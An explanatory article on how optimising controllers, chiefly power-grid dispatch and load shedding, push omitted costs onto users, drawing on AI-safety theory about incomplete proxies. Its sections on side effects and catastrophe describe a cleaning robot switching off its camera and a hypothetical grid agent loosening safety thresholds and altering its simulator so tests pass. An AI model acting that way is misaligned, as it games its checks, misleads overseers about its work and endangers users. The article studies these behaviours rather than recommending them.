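# Side effects of optimising controllers: how efficient control can shift costs onto users

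## What an optimising controller is and which costs it can leave out

An optimising controller is a system that repeatedly chooses actions to minimise a stated cost or maximise a stated reward. Electricity companies use such controllers to decide which power stations run, building managers to set heating and cooling, and cities to time traffic lights. The US Department of Energy's *The Value of Economic Dispatch* (2005) reviewed earlier studies and put the savings from running many companies' power stations as one fleet at one to five per cent of wholesale electricity costs.

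The stated cost is seldom the only cost. A low-cost plan for a power grid may leave it one failure away from a blackout, and a cooling schedule that saves energy may leave someone's bedroom too hot to sleep in. An unmodelled cost is a harm like these that is missing from both the quantity the controller minimises and the limits it must stay within. It can grow while the stated cost falls, so an owner who monitors only the stated cost will see an improvement and miss the harm.

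### One hour on a power grid

Grid operators call their version of the task economic dispatch. US law defines it as running power stations "at the lowest cost to reliably serve consumers", within the operating limits of the plants and the lines. For example, an operator at five in the afternoon might have to plan the hour from six to seven.

The controller first measures the output of each power plant, the flow on each line and the load, which is the total power customers are drawing. A model uses these measurements to predict how much the load will rise by six o'clock, how fast each plant can change its output, and how the power will divide among the lines if one plant gives more and another less. The objective is the quantity to minimise, here the bill for fuel and other running costs. The constraints are limits that every plan must respect, however much money breaking them would save.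 Here, supply must match load and no line may overheat. Software searches for the cheapest plan that satisfies the constraints, then sends each plant an instruction, which is the action. Conditions may have changed by then, for example because clouds have covered a solar farm, so the loop starts again with new measurements.

Many real operators run this loop on two timescales. They choose a day ahead which plants to switch on, since a big steam plant can need hours to start, and then recompute the output of the running plants about every five minutes. The calculation starts with the cheapest plants and works upwards. It then simulates losing one plant or line at a time. If a loss would break a limit, it brings in a more expensive plant and checks again. In Texas, the software makes these selections automatically, according to ERCOT's *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B)* (2025),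 a fact sheet from the company that operates most of the state's grid.

### The margins that keep a grid running

Storing large amounts of electricity is still expensive, so generation has to match load from moment to moment. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), written by staff of the US federal energy regulator, compares the system to a tank of water with a tap and a drain. The water level stands for the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 cycles a second in North America. When a large plant fails, generation falls below load and the frequency drops. If it drops far enough, automatic switches cut power to some customers to keep the rest of the grid running, which is called load shedding.

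Operators try to avoid reaching that point by holding reserve, which is generating capacity kept ready in case a plant or line fails. Some of it must already be running in step with the grid and able to deliver in full within ten minutes. Operators also follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component. After a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to return the grid to a state where it could survive another.

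Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure on the lines, needs its own limits. Low voltage can damage motors, and if voltage falls far enough, it can collapse uncontrollably. High voltage can break through insulation and cause dangerous arcs. It tends to occur when load is light, so a lightly loaded grid can still be unsafe. Plants and other equipment keep voltage within its limits by supplying or absorbing reactive power, the part of electricity that sustains the electric and magnetic fields of alternating-current equipment.

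The operator can also use demand response programmes, which reduce or shift customers' electricity use when supply is tight, for instance by turning off air conditioners in the hottest part of the day. This reduces the load on the grid but leaves customers' homes warmer.

To see what the margins cost, suppose a grid has a load of 900 megawatts (MW) and three plants. Plant C takes hours to start and cannot run below 100 MW.

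| | Capacity | Cost per megawatt-hour | Cheapest plan | Plan that meets the N-1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 500 MW | $20 | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| Plant B | 500 MW | $40 | 400 MW | 300 MW |
| Plant C | 500 MW | $90 | off | 100 MW |
| Cost of the hour | | | $26,000 | $31,000 |

Under the cheapest plan, if either A or B fails, the other can deliver only 500 MW, and the operator has to cut off 400 MW of load. Under the more expensive plan, if one plant fails, the other two can always make up the lost output. On most evenings no plant fails, and the only difference customers notice is $5,000 on the bill.

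### Pricing a cost, bounding it or leaving it out

A designer who knows about the risk of that 400 MW cut can add a penalty for it to the objective. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) gives the general form. In simplified notation, the controller minimises *f*(*x*) + *γE*(*x*), where *x* is the plan, *f* the original cost, *E* the harm to other people and *γ* the weight on that harm. The controller will then accept some harm if the saving is big enough, and *γ* determines how big it must be.

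For power cuts, the weight is called the value of lost load, which is what it costs customers to go without one megawatt-hour. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024), which surveyed Texan customers for ERCOT, put it at $35,685 for a one-hour cut. If the chance that A or B fails in the hour is one in a thousand, and the resulting cut lasts the full hour, the expected cost of the cheap plan's risk is about $14,300, so it is worth spending $5,000 to run plant C. But the same survey valued a lost megawatt-hour at only $3,964 for households. With that figure and the same grid, the expected cost is about $1,600, and plant C stays off.

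Such prices can also stay too low for a long time. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the American Midwest, priced lost load at $3,500 per megawatt-hour until the federal regulator let it move to $10,000 (Cook, 2025, *FERC Approves Increase in MISO Value of Lost Load to $10K*). The harm from a power cut probably didn't nearly triple at that moment, so the old price had probably been too low for some time.

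A constraint works without a price. The N-1 rule forbids the cheap plan in the example, however much it would save and however rarely plants fail. Designers also use constraints to bring public purposes into dispatch, such as state requirements for renewable power and limits on emissions. But the controller gets no credit for doing better than the limit, so it ranks a plan that barely passes above one with room to spare if the first is a dollar cheaper. Somebody also has to choose the limit, and the constraint gives no protection if the limit is set in the wrong place.

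Texas recently changed how it handles reserve. Until December 2025, its real-time software treated reserve assignments as fixed from the day before, so they worked much like a constraint. Since 5 December, the software has put energy and reserve into one objective every five minutes and computed for each plant whether a megawatt is worth more as energy now or as reserve. ERCOT estimated beforehand that the change would save $2.5 to $6.4 billion a year in energy costs. Drake (2026), ERCOT's director of market design, says in the presentation *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program* that early results are in line with expectations. Drake adds that staff are still watching for unintended consequences, and that the curves setting the value of each kind of reserve are due for review.

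The designer may also leave the cost out altogether, on purpose or not, by setting *γ* = 0 and putting no limit on *E*. Two plans with the same fuel bill then rank equal even if one exposes a town to a blackout, and if that plan costs one dollar less, the controller chooses it. Computer scientists have since proved that, under certain conditions, optimisation pushes an omitted quantity steadily in the wrong direction.

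### Why designers leave costs out

Some costs are very hard to measure. Brattle's survey on power outages in Texas was careful, but its estimate still depended heavily on judgement. Households said what they would pay to avoid hypothetical outages, while businesses estimated their losses. Among households in the parts of Texas open to retail competition, about three per cent completed the survey. The estimate was $666,907 per megawatt-hour for small businesses and $22,721 for larger ones, mainly because dividing a moderate loss by a very small amount of electricity gives an enormous figure. Leaving out the big customers who connect directly to high-voltage lines would have raised the overall value from $35,685 to $61,394. Willingness to pay can also understate need, because a poor household may offer little for power that it badly needs. The Texas regulator adopted the $35,685 figure in August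 2024, and Utility Dive reported that it would be used in planning studies. The figure is rough, but it is better than leaving the cost out, which would count it as zero.

Other costs fall on people who have no part in the design and no say in how the results are scored. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that speeds through puddles and soaks people on the pavement. If the objective is travel time, driving fast through the puddle is optimal because the passenger arrives sooner.

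A controller can also leave out consequences that come later. Some power stations may emit only a certain amount over a period. A controller that counted only this hour's fuel bill would run a cheap plant hard in spring, and the plant would use up its allowance and be unavailable at the summer peak. Dispatchers plan for this, so their calculations have to cover more than a single day. Nokhiz and colleagues list the preference for short-term goals, along with ignorance and error, as a common cause of harm from optimisation. Their example is an office that assigns time slots at the water cooler. The queue disappears at once, but the loss of casual conversation, and of the cooperation that grew out of it, takes longer to show.

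Designers also leave out some costs because they never thought of them. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. The designers had evidently not pictured customers who sleep on the floor, and the problem was discovered only after the product reached Asia. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a side effect is fairly easy to notice when it stops a machine from finishing its task, but designers usually miss one that doesn't interfere with the task. Performance figures are therefore a poor way to find unmodelled costs, since they mostly record whether the task got done.

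### Side effects, reward hacking, faults and externalities

A side effect is a change the controller causes that its task did not call for. Some side effects are welcome, but the harmful ones are the concern here. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the term "negative side effects" into AI safety. In its example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. A designer could penalise breaking the vase, but a room holds many breakable things and a list will miss some of them. That difficulty led researchers to impact measures, which penalise an action according to how much it changes the world relative to a baseline.

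Amodei and colleagues separate side effects from reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in how its designers score success. Their cleaning robot, rewarded for an office with no visible mess, might switch off its own camera and get a perfect score while the office stays dirty. With a side effect, the system does complete the task: the box arrives, and the dispatch plan is as cheap as recorded. A grid controller that lowered its recorded costs by corrupting a meter would be hacking its reward, and an audit of the meters would catch it. The same audit would miss a controller that lowers costs by running with thin reserves, because its readings are accurate and it is doing what its designers asked.

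A side effect also does not require a fault, meaning a part that breaks or a program that fails to meet its specification. In an MIT thesis on hazard analysis, John Thomas notes that accidents can happen in systems that operate exactly as designed, with no component failure. Investigators who look only for a broken part will find nothing to repair in these cases. Many real events involve both a fault and a side effect. In the three-plant example, the failure of plant A is a fault, but whether a town loses power depends on a choice the controller made earlier, when everything was working.

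Unmodelled costs overlap heavily with an older idea in economics, the externality. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, explains an externality as an effect on people who are not directly involved in a transaction and whose gain or loss the price does not fully capture, such as smoke from a factory. Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as a stand-in for the real aim of avoiding negative externalities, since a side effect that everybody likes needs no remedy. But some externalities involve no controller, as when a factory pollutes a river, and some unmodelled costs fall on the controller's own customer. For example, a tenant who signed up for a cheaper tariff may now have a flat that overheats in the afternoon. The objective omits her discomfort, but the textbook definition of an externality fits her badly because she is a party to the deal.

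### Learned and conventional controllers

Some of the controllers in the cases that follow use machine learning, in particular reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Others run conventional optimisation software, such as dispatch software, or follow fixed rules that engineers wrote to meet a target. Power grids still rely mostly on conventional software for daily operations. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70 per cent of grid operators reported using AI to plan and maintain equipment, but only 23 per cent reported using it in daily operations such as forecasting load.

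In all of these cases, the gap arises because the people who write the objective and the constraints leave out a cost. Either a trained network or a forty-year-old algorithm may then search for the best plan, but a better search does not restore the missing cost. The gap is harder to inspect in a trained network, which has no list of constraints like the one an engineer can read in a dispatch program to see that a limit is missing. CSIS warns that operators find it difficult to check the output of such systems before acting on it.

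## Why an omitted cost tends to grow under optimisation

Suppose a grid depends on a 100 MW power plant that fails in one per cent of hours. The operator can hold reserve against a failure for €8 per megawatt per hour. In an hour when the plant fails, each megawatt that the reserve does not cover costs users €10,000. On average, going without one megawatt of reserve saves the operator €8 an hour and costs users €100 an hour.

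A controller that minimises only the operator's bill buys no reserve, because reserve adds to the bill and the objective omits users' losses from outages. This happens even though the objective does not reward outages. Compared with full cover, buying no reserve saves the operator €800 an hour and imposes an expected loss of €10,000 an hour on users.

If a regulator then requires at least 60 MW of reserve, the controller buys exactly 60. The operator pays €480 an hour, and users still bear an expected loss of €4,000, because a failure leaves 40 MW uncovered.

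| What the controller minimises | Reserve | Operator's cost per hour | Users' expected loss per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's bill | 0 MW | €0 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Operator's bill, with a 60 MW floor | 60 MW | €480 | €4,000 | €4,480 |
| Operator's bill plus users' losses | 100 MW | €800 | €0 | €800 |

### Why the optimum sits on its limit

The controller saves €8 for each megawatt of reserve it drops, so it cuts reserve to the 60 MW floor. Whenever an objective keeps improving as some quantity falls, the optimiser reduces that quantity until it reaches a limit. Engineers call such a limit binding. The 60 MW floor would not bind a controller that counted users' losses, because that controller would buy 100 MW anyway. So if an operator holds exactly the required reserve month after month, a regulator can infer that the operator's objective values extra reserve at less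 than its price.

A binding limit has a shadow price, which is the change in the best achievable cost when the limit moves by one unit. Raising the floor from 60 to 61 MW adds €8 to the operator's bill, so the shadow price is €8 per megawatt. Optimisation software usually reports shadow prices along with the plan, which is useful to anyone with an independent estimate of the benefit. Here the extra megawatt is worth €100 to users, so any floor below 100 MW is too low.

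But the software calculates the shadow price from the stated costs alone, so it would still be €8 if a failure cost users ten times as much. The low figure means only that more safety would be cheap, but an owner might take it to mean that the limit hardly matters.

### A model with missing attributes

The reserve example has one stated cost and one omitted cost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the general case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. People value *L* attributes of the world, such as money, reliability and comfort, and more of each is better. A utility function *U*(*s*) gives their overall satisfaction, where *s* lists the level of every attribute. Limited resources restrict the possible states to those with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. *C* rises with every attribute, so more of any attribute uses more of the shared resources. Each attribute *i* also has a lower bound *b<sub>i</sub>*.

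The designer gives the controller a proxy, an objective that covers only *J* of the *L* attributes. The controller then changes the world step by step, passing only through possible states, until the proxy reaches its maximum. In the reserve example, the two attributes are money saved, *m*, and reserve, *r*. The resource limit is *m* + 8*r* ≤ 800, the proxy is *m*, and the lower bound on *r* is zero.

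By Theorem 1, if this process settles at a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. To prove this, suppose that an omitted attribute *k* were still above its bound in the final state. The controller could lower *k* slightly and use the shared resource this frees to raise an attribute *j* that the proxy covers. The new state would be possible and would score higher, because the proxy rises with *j* and does not depend on *k*. The original state therefore could not have been final.

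Each step of this argument cuts the reserve by one megawatt and gains €8, until no reserve is left. If a regulator requires at least 60 MW, the theorem implies that the reserve will end at 60 MW.

The theorem does not establish whether reaching the lower bound is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". If reserve cost €120 per megawatt instead of €8, holding none would be right, since each megawatt saves users only €100.

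### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility to or below any given level. For every utility level *u*, the states that are both possible and worth at least *u* must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worth less than *u*. The lower bound of some omitted attribute must also be low enough, and how low depends on *u*.

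The set of possible states with utility of at least *u* is compact, so one of these states has the highest proxy score. If the omitted attribute can still fall, the controller can trade some of it away and exceed that score. Every state that scores higher has utility below *u*, and the controller eventually reaches such states and stays among them. Compactness is also necessary, because without it a controller could fully optimise some incomplete proxy while utility kept returning to *u* or higher.

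An example in the paper is a system that recommends content online. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has five units of each and a utility of 20. But well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. This proxy peaks at about 7.1 units of each. If diversity and well-being can fall no lower than zero, utility ends at about 14.1.

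Utility rises at first, however, because the system begins with plenty of diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this with what they call sensitivity, the utility gained from raising an attribute per unit of the shared resource used. In this example, sensitivity falls as an attribute grows, so moving resources from a plentiful attribute to a scarce one raises utility. At the best state, all the sensitivities are equal, and their common value is the shadow price of the shared resource. Beyond that point, every further trade lowers utility while the proxy keeps rising.

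### How well the assumptions fit real controllers

The model applies only when attributes compete, and at first they often don't. Switching off the lights in empty rooms saves energy without leaving anyone in the dark, and RAND, an American research institute, has found that efficient control can even raise a grid's reserves. The conflict starts once the controller has made all the savings that don't affect users and can cut the bill further only by dimming rooms that people are using. A pilot that stops before that point will therefore look better than the same controller pushed harder.

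*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) also includes scarcity among its five axioms, and proves that any optimised AI agent puts too little effort into qualities that its evaluation does not cover. The argument adapts the economists Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model of workers with several tasks.

Both of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems also assume that optimisation runs to completion. Dispatch software comes close, since it runs a new search for the cheapest plan every few minutes. A learned controller may fall well short of full optimisation because its training ended early or because it never found the plan that saves the most. It may then do less harm than a better optimiser with the same objective, so an upgrade could leave users worse off.

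The harm depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. Reserve can't fall below zero, so the expected loss in the example can't exceed €10,000 an hour, and Theorem 2's unlimited loss doesn't arise. Similarly, an unheated flat won't get much colder than the air outside, though in January that can still be very cold. Real systems nearly always have some such limit, so it is useful to ask how bad conditions would be for a given controller's users at that limit.

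### When leaving a cost out is harmless, or better

Omitting a cost does little damage if the cost is small under every possible plan. If it always lies between zero and €50 an hour, for example, the controller's choice can be at most €50 an hour worse than the best plan, however hard it optimises. But a cost that is small under the plans an operator has used so far may be enormous under a plan that nobody has tried, and a strong optimiser is likely to try that plan if its other costs are low.

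*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. The controller's objective matches these values for the first three settings but wrongly scores the crash at 1, so the controller chooses the crash.

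Leaving a cost out can be better than including a bad estimate of it. In the earlier case where reserve costs €120 per megawatt, suppose the designer overestimates the users' loss at €15,000 per megawatt instead of €10,000. The controller then values a megawatt of reserve at €150 an hour and buys all 100 megawatts. It spends €12,000 an hour to avoid a loss of €10,000. A controller that ignored outages would have bought no reserve, and total costs would have been €2,000 an hour lower.

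Holding the omitted attributes fixed also removes the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a controller never changes them, and its proxy values the others correctly, then every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. But it is hard to hold fixed a long list of attributes that nobody has written down. They also show that people can keep utility rising by updating the objective as conditions change, if the controller wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react.

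### Costs that are named but underweighted

Naming every cost may not avoid the problem the theorems describe, because a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people want. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy does harm. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth finds Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result insightful but objects that it covers only proxies that ignore some attributes completely.

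In the reserve example, such a proxy can do exactly as badly as one that omits outages. Suppose reserve costs €8 again, and the designer prices the users' loss at €500 per megawatt. The controller then values a megawatt of reserve at €5 an hour, which is less than it costs, so it buys none. It also buys none at any other price below €800, but buys all 100 MW at any price above that. Because the cost per megawatt is constant, there is no outcome in between, so a designer who gradually raised the price would see no improvement until it passed €800.

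Cross and colleagues prove a general version for objectives that rise with every attribute people care about but may trade one attribute against another at the wrong rate. Such an objective always leads to an efficient state, where nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. But efficient states can differ greatly in value, and if one is very bad, some objective of this kind leads to it. Their example is a restaurant controller whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on the weights, its best plan may be to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

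The theorem proves that such objectives exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how likely a designer is to end up with one. The revision of MISO's price for lost load suggests that the risk is plausible for electricity.

### Very capable systems and the meaning of catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that earlier work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, left unclear whether designers could easily avoid the worst outcomes. They imagine an AI agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Loosening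 the thresholds is a side effect, because outages do become rarer, while altering the simulator is reward hacking.

A designer who noticed either trick could patch the objective. The paper's main theorem sets a minimum on how much the designer would have to specify in advance to make patches unnecessary. In simplified notation, a safe fixed objective must carry at least *D*/*p* bits of information about what people want. *D* measures the gap between acceptable performance and the performance of outcomes unrelated to people's wishes. *p* is the highest chance a capable agent could have of bringing about any single outcome if it tried. A small *p* raises the requirement because the objective has to rank many fallback outcomes correctly in case the preferred ones are impossible.

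Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on the numbers. Suppose acceptable performance is 0.5 on a scale that ends at 1, outcomes unrelated to people's wishes score about 0.001, and *p* is one in a million. The bound is then about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues envisage far more, with terabytes to describe one safe outcome and millions or billions of outcomes to cover.

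The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. This assumption fits a power grid poorly, because a designer who knows that cutting off 400 MW is bad also knows that cutting off 500 MW is worse. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, and argue that the requirement could remain just as large. The result is probably too pessimistic for a dispatch program with a few dozen well-understood quantities. It applies better to agents that can rewrite the software around them.

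The same paper has a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. If the agent may depart only a limited distance from its default behaviour, even an objective that carries very little information can improve on the default. This fits the recommender example, where utility rose before it fell. Stopping early is therefore a remedy by itself, although it gives up whatever good a stronger optimiser might have found.

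Results of this kind often measure a controller against the best possible outcome, which almost no controller achieves. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two other benchmarks. The baseline value is what people would have without the controller. The orthogonal value is what they would get from a course of events unrelated to their wishes. In the computer game Minecraft, such a course of events might leave a random arrangement of blocks where players had built a city.

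Performance *V* is then catastrophic to degree *η*, a number between 0 and 1, if *V* ≤ *ηV*<sub>orthogonal</sub> + (1 − *η*)*V*<sub>baseline</sub>. In a small simulated world, the baseline value was about 7.8 and the orthogonal value was 0, so a controller that achieved 3.9 would be catastrophic to degree one half. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline.

Whether an ordinary controller is an improvement also depends on the baseline. With the 60 MW floor, the reserve controller's total cost to everyone is €4,480 an hour, far above the minimum of €800. If it replaced a dispatcher who held 40 MW, it lowered the total from €6,320. If the dispatcher held 80 MW, it raised the total from €2,640 while cutting the operator's bill by €160 an hour. Knowing which case applies requires a record of how much reserve the dispatcher held.

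### Fragility to disturbances that nobody planned for

The missing item may also be a kind of event. Carlson and Doyle (1999), in *Highly optimized tolerance*, gave that name to a pattern they saw in engineered systems and living things. Systems tuned to perform well under expected disturbances can be extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances.

They illustrate the idea with a forest on a square grid. Each square either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The designer knows where sparks are more likely to land and wants as many trees as possible left, on average, after the spark. In a short preprint on the same model, Carlson and Doyle built a forest by adding trees one at a time, each where it most improved the expected result. On a 32-by-32 grid, more than 90 per cent of the squares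 still held trees after an average fire.

The layout achieves this by putting most of its firebreaks where sparks are common and leaving large unbroken blocks of trees where sparks are rare. As a result, most fires are small but a few are very large. If one tree grows in a firebreak, fire spreads across the break. If sparks land evenly across the forest instead, large fires become more common than small ones. A randomly planted forest burns worse on average, but neither change affects it much.

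This objective counts every burnt tree, so it includes all the costs to the forest's owner, but it makes no allowance for sparks in unexpected places. Firebreaks against those sparks would take up squares that could hold trees, so the optimiser removes them, just as it removed the reserve. Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, derived the same mixture of robustness and fragility from a broader family of problems that trade spending on resources against losses.

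Carlson and Doyle stress that the forest represents no specific system, so it illustrates a mechanism but is not evidence of how often grids fail this way. They do name power networks as systems with the same features, since these withstand most disturbances but occasionally suffer huge cascading failures from a small initial event. Engineers usually respond by accepting a somewhat lower yield in return for a wider safety margin. The N-1 rule gives a grid such a margin, but does not by itself guarantee protection if two components fail at once, and a controller that minimises cost will give up any protection beyond the rule if doing so saves money.

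## Power cuts that minimise the total and fall on the same customers

When a grid loses more plants or lines than its reserves can cover, the operator has to cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied. The operator usually tries to cut as little power as possible in total. That objective doesn't account for how the outages are divided among customers, so a town in an awkward position on the network can lose power in one emergency after another, even though the total cut is minimised each time.

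### The smallest total

Engineers call this calculation the minimum load shedding problem. If *d<sub>i</sub>* is the power, in megawatts, that the operator cuts from town *i*, the controller solves:

minimise *d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *d<sub>n</sub>*

No town can lose more power than it was drawing, generation must equal the remaining load, and no line may carry more than its rating. Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023) note in *Fairly Extreme* that operators routinely use some version of this minimisation problem to restore damaged grids and plan preventive shutoffs.

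Moving one megawatt of cuts from one town to another leaves the total unchanged, so a plan that takes 30 MW from one town ranks equal to a plan that takes 3 MW from each of ten. Past outages don't affect the total either, so a town that lost power last week counts the same as one that never has, and the thirtieth hour without heating adds no more than the first.

Suppose the flow on an overloaded line must fall by 30 MW. Power reaches three towns by several routes, so the effect of a cut on the line depends on the town. Each megawatt cut in town A reduces the flow by 1 MW, compared with 0.6 MW for town B and 0.5 MW for town C. The smallest total cut is 30 MW, all from A, because cutting only B would take 50 MW and cutting only C would take 60 MW. A controller that minimises the total will therefore cut A every time the line overloads this way, and would do so even if B's figure were 0.99.

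Equal cuts would take 14.3 MW from each town, or 42.9 MW in all, compared with a minimum of 30 MW. The price of fairness is the proportional rise in the total when the cuts must be spread more evenly. Here it is 12.9/30, or 0.43.

The Gini index, which economists use for incomes, measures how uneven the cuts are. For *n* towns, it is the sum of the absolute differences between every pair of cuts, divided by (*n* − 1) times the total cut. It is 0 when all towns lose the same amount and 1 when a single town takes the whole cut. The table applies several rules to the example.

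| What the controller does | A | B | C | Total | Price of fairness | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises the total | 30 MW | 0 | 0 | 30 MW | 0 | 1 |
| Minimises the total, with double weight on A | 0 | 50 MW | 0 | 50 MW | 0.67 | 1 |
| Minimises the total, with a fairness constraint (*ε* = 0.5) | 24.0 MW | 7.4 MW | 3.2 MW | 34.5 MW | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Minimises the sum of squared cuts | 18.6 MW | 11.2 MW | 9.3 MW | 39.1 MW | 0.30 | 0.24 |
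| Minimises the largest cut | 14.3 MW | 14.3 MW | 14.3 MW | 42.9 MW | 0.43 | 0 |

### Weights and fairness constraints

A designer who wants to protect town A might double the weight on its outages. Each megawatt of relief from A then adds 2 to the weighted sum, while each megawatt from B adds 1.67, so the controller cuts 50 MW from B every time. The outages are larger than before and still all fall on one town.

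Sundar and colleagues found much the same on a standard test network with 14 buses, the points where lines, plants and customers connect. They ran 9,765 scenarios, each with a different random set of five damaged lines. Minimising the total gave a mean Gini index of 0.86, and in the worst scenarios one load bore the whole outage. They then doubled the weight on two of the loads. This moved outages from those two to others, and the mean Gini index fell only to 0.85. (The caption to these results swaps the meanings of the Gini index and a second fairness index. By the paper's own definition, a Gini index of 1 is the most unfair result.)

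Another approach is to give large cuts more than proportional weight, for instance by minimising the sum of the squared cuts. If the harm from an outage grows faster than its size, a plain sum understates the harm to the worst-hit town, and the sum of squares may be closer to the total harm. Sundar and colleagues also tried higher powers, but raising the power did not reliably make the plan fairer. They report a price of fairness as high as 7,280 for tenth powers, which can't be right for an exact solution, because with ten loads a plan that minimises a sum of powers never cuts more than ten times the smallest total. The software probably stopped early in cases where all the tenth powers were close to zero.

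Their own proposal keeps the plain total as the objective and adds a constraint:

(1 − *ε* + *ε*√*n*) × √(*d*<sub>1</sub>² + … + *d<sub>n</sub>*²) ≤ *d*<sub>1</sub> + … + *d<sub>n</sub>*

The square root of the summed squares of the towns' cuts equals the total if one town bears all the cuts, and equals the total divided by √*n* if all *n* towns share them equally. The designer sets *ε* between 0, which permits any plan, and 1, which requires equal cuts. Raising *ε* never permits new plans, so it cannot lower the smallest possible total.

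The largest price of fairness in any scenario was 0.24 at *ε* = 0.1, 1.42 at 0.5 and 4.02 at 0.9. The last figure means cutting five times as much power as necessary. Some damaged networks can't share the cuts evenly enough to meet the higher values of *ε*. Every scenario had a solution up to *ε* = 0.5, but 1,715 had none at 0.9, and only 634 had one at full equality.

Weights worked much better when combined with this constraint. At *ε* = 0.6, doubling the weight on the two favoured loads reduced their share of the outages from 17.9 to 2.5 per cent. The constraint stopped the controller from concentrating the displaced outages on one or two other loads.

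### When sharing is cheap

In the three-town example, sharing the cuts equally increases the total power cut by about 43%, which is the largest relief figure divided by the average, minus one (1/0.7 − 1). The total rises because a megawatt cut in A relieves the line twice as much as one in C. If the grid were short of generation instead, a megawatt cut anywhere would help almost equally, apart from line losses, and sharing would increase the total very little.

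In *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization*, Fang, Wang and Ding (2024) tested such a shortage, also on a 14-bus network. They doubled demand and removed the largest generator, which forced cuts of at least 78 MW. With no effective fairness limit, the cuts fell on three buses, one of which lost almost all its power. Capping the Gini index at 0.05 spread the cuts across the network and raised the total by only 1.03 MW, or about 1.3 per cent.

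They calculated the index from the share of each bus's demand that was cut. Equal shares are a different standard from equal megawatts, since losing 14 MW might black out a village but barely affect a city. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (De Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standards in use for local networks, which range from equal treatment to rewards for merit. A designer has to choose a standard before calculating a price of fairness, because the price depends on that choice.

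After a disaster, too, some ways of making the power supply fairer reduce efficiency less than others. *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026) models an operator who must both send crews to reconnect isolated areas and divide limited power among areas that are already connected. The second decision leaves more room to redistribute. Improving service to a poorly served area can require changing the order of repairs, but directing scarce power to vulnerable communities sometimes reduces efficiency only slightly. A stronger preference for fairness therefore need not cause a proportionally larger loss of efficiency.

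### Shutoffs to prevent wildfires

Faulty power lines have started severe wildfires, so utilities switch off lines in dangerous weather. They typically switch off every line whose local risk exceeds a threshold. An optimiser can instead choose all the lines together by minimising a weighted sum of lost load and remaining wildfire risk. Kody, West and Molzahn (2022), in *Sharing the Load*, point out that many sets of lines may remove about the same risk while blacking out different communities. An optimiser that doesn't account for which communities lose power may black out the same ones throughout a fire season.

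Their method plans one day at a time, in two steps. The first step finds the best plan without a fairness term. The second adds that term and finds a new plan, whose wildfire risk can be at most 5 per cent higher than the first plan's. A parameter *β*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on total lost load, and 1 − *β* is the weight on fairness. After each day, the program adds the actual outages to a running tally for each bus, in which older outages gradually count for less.

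Kody and colleagues compared three fairness terms. The first penalises the largest tally at any bus. The second multiplies each new cut by the outages the bus has already had, so the penalty for cutting power there again grows with each outage. The third penalises the gap between the largest and smallest tallies.

The test covered ten days of high fire risk, from 13 to 22 June 2021. It applied risk forecasts from the US Geological Survey and real Californian demand patterns to a synthetic network of 73 buses and 120 lines set in southern California, Arizona and Nevada.

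| Fairness term | Share of demand cut | Share of wildfire risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 92.8% |
| Penalty weighted by past outages (*β* = 0.75) | 14.7% | 92.5% |
| Penalty on the range (*β* = 0.25) | 43.7% | 92.5% |

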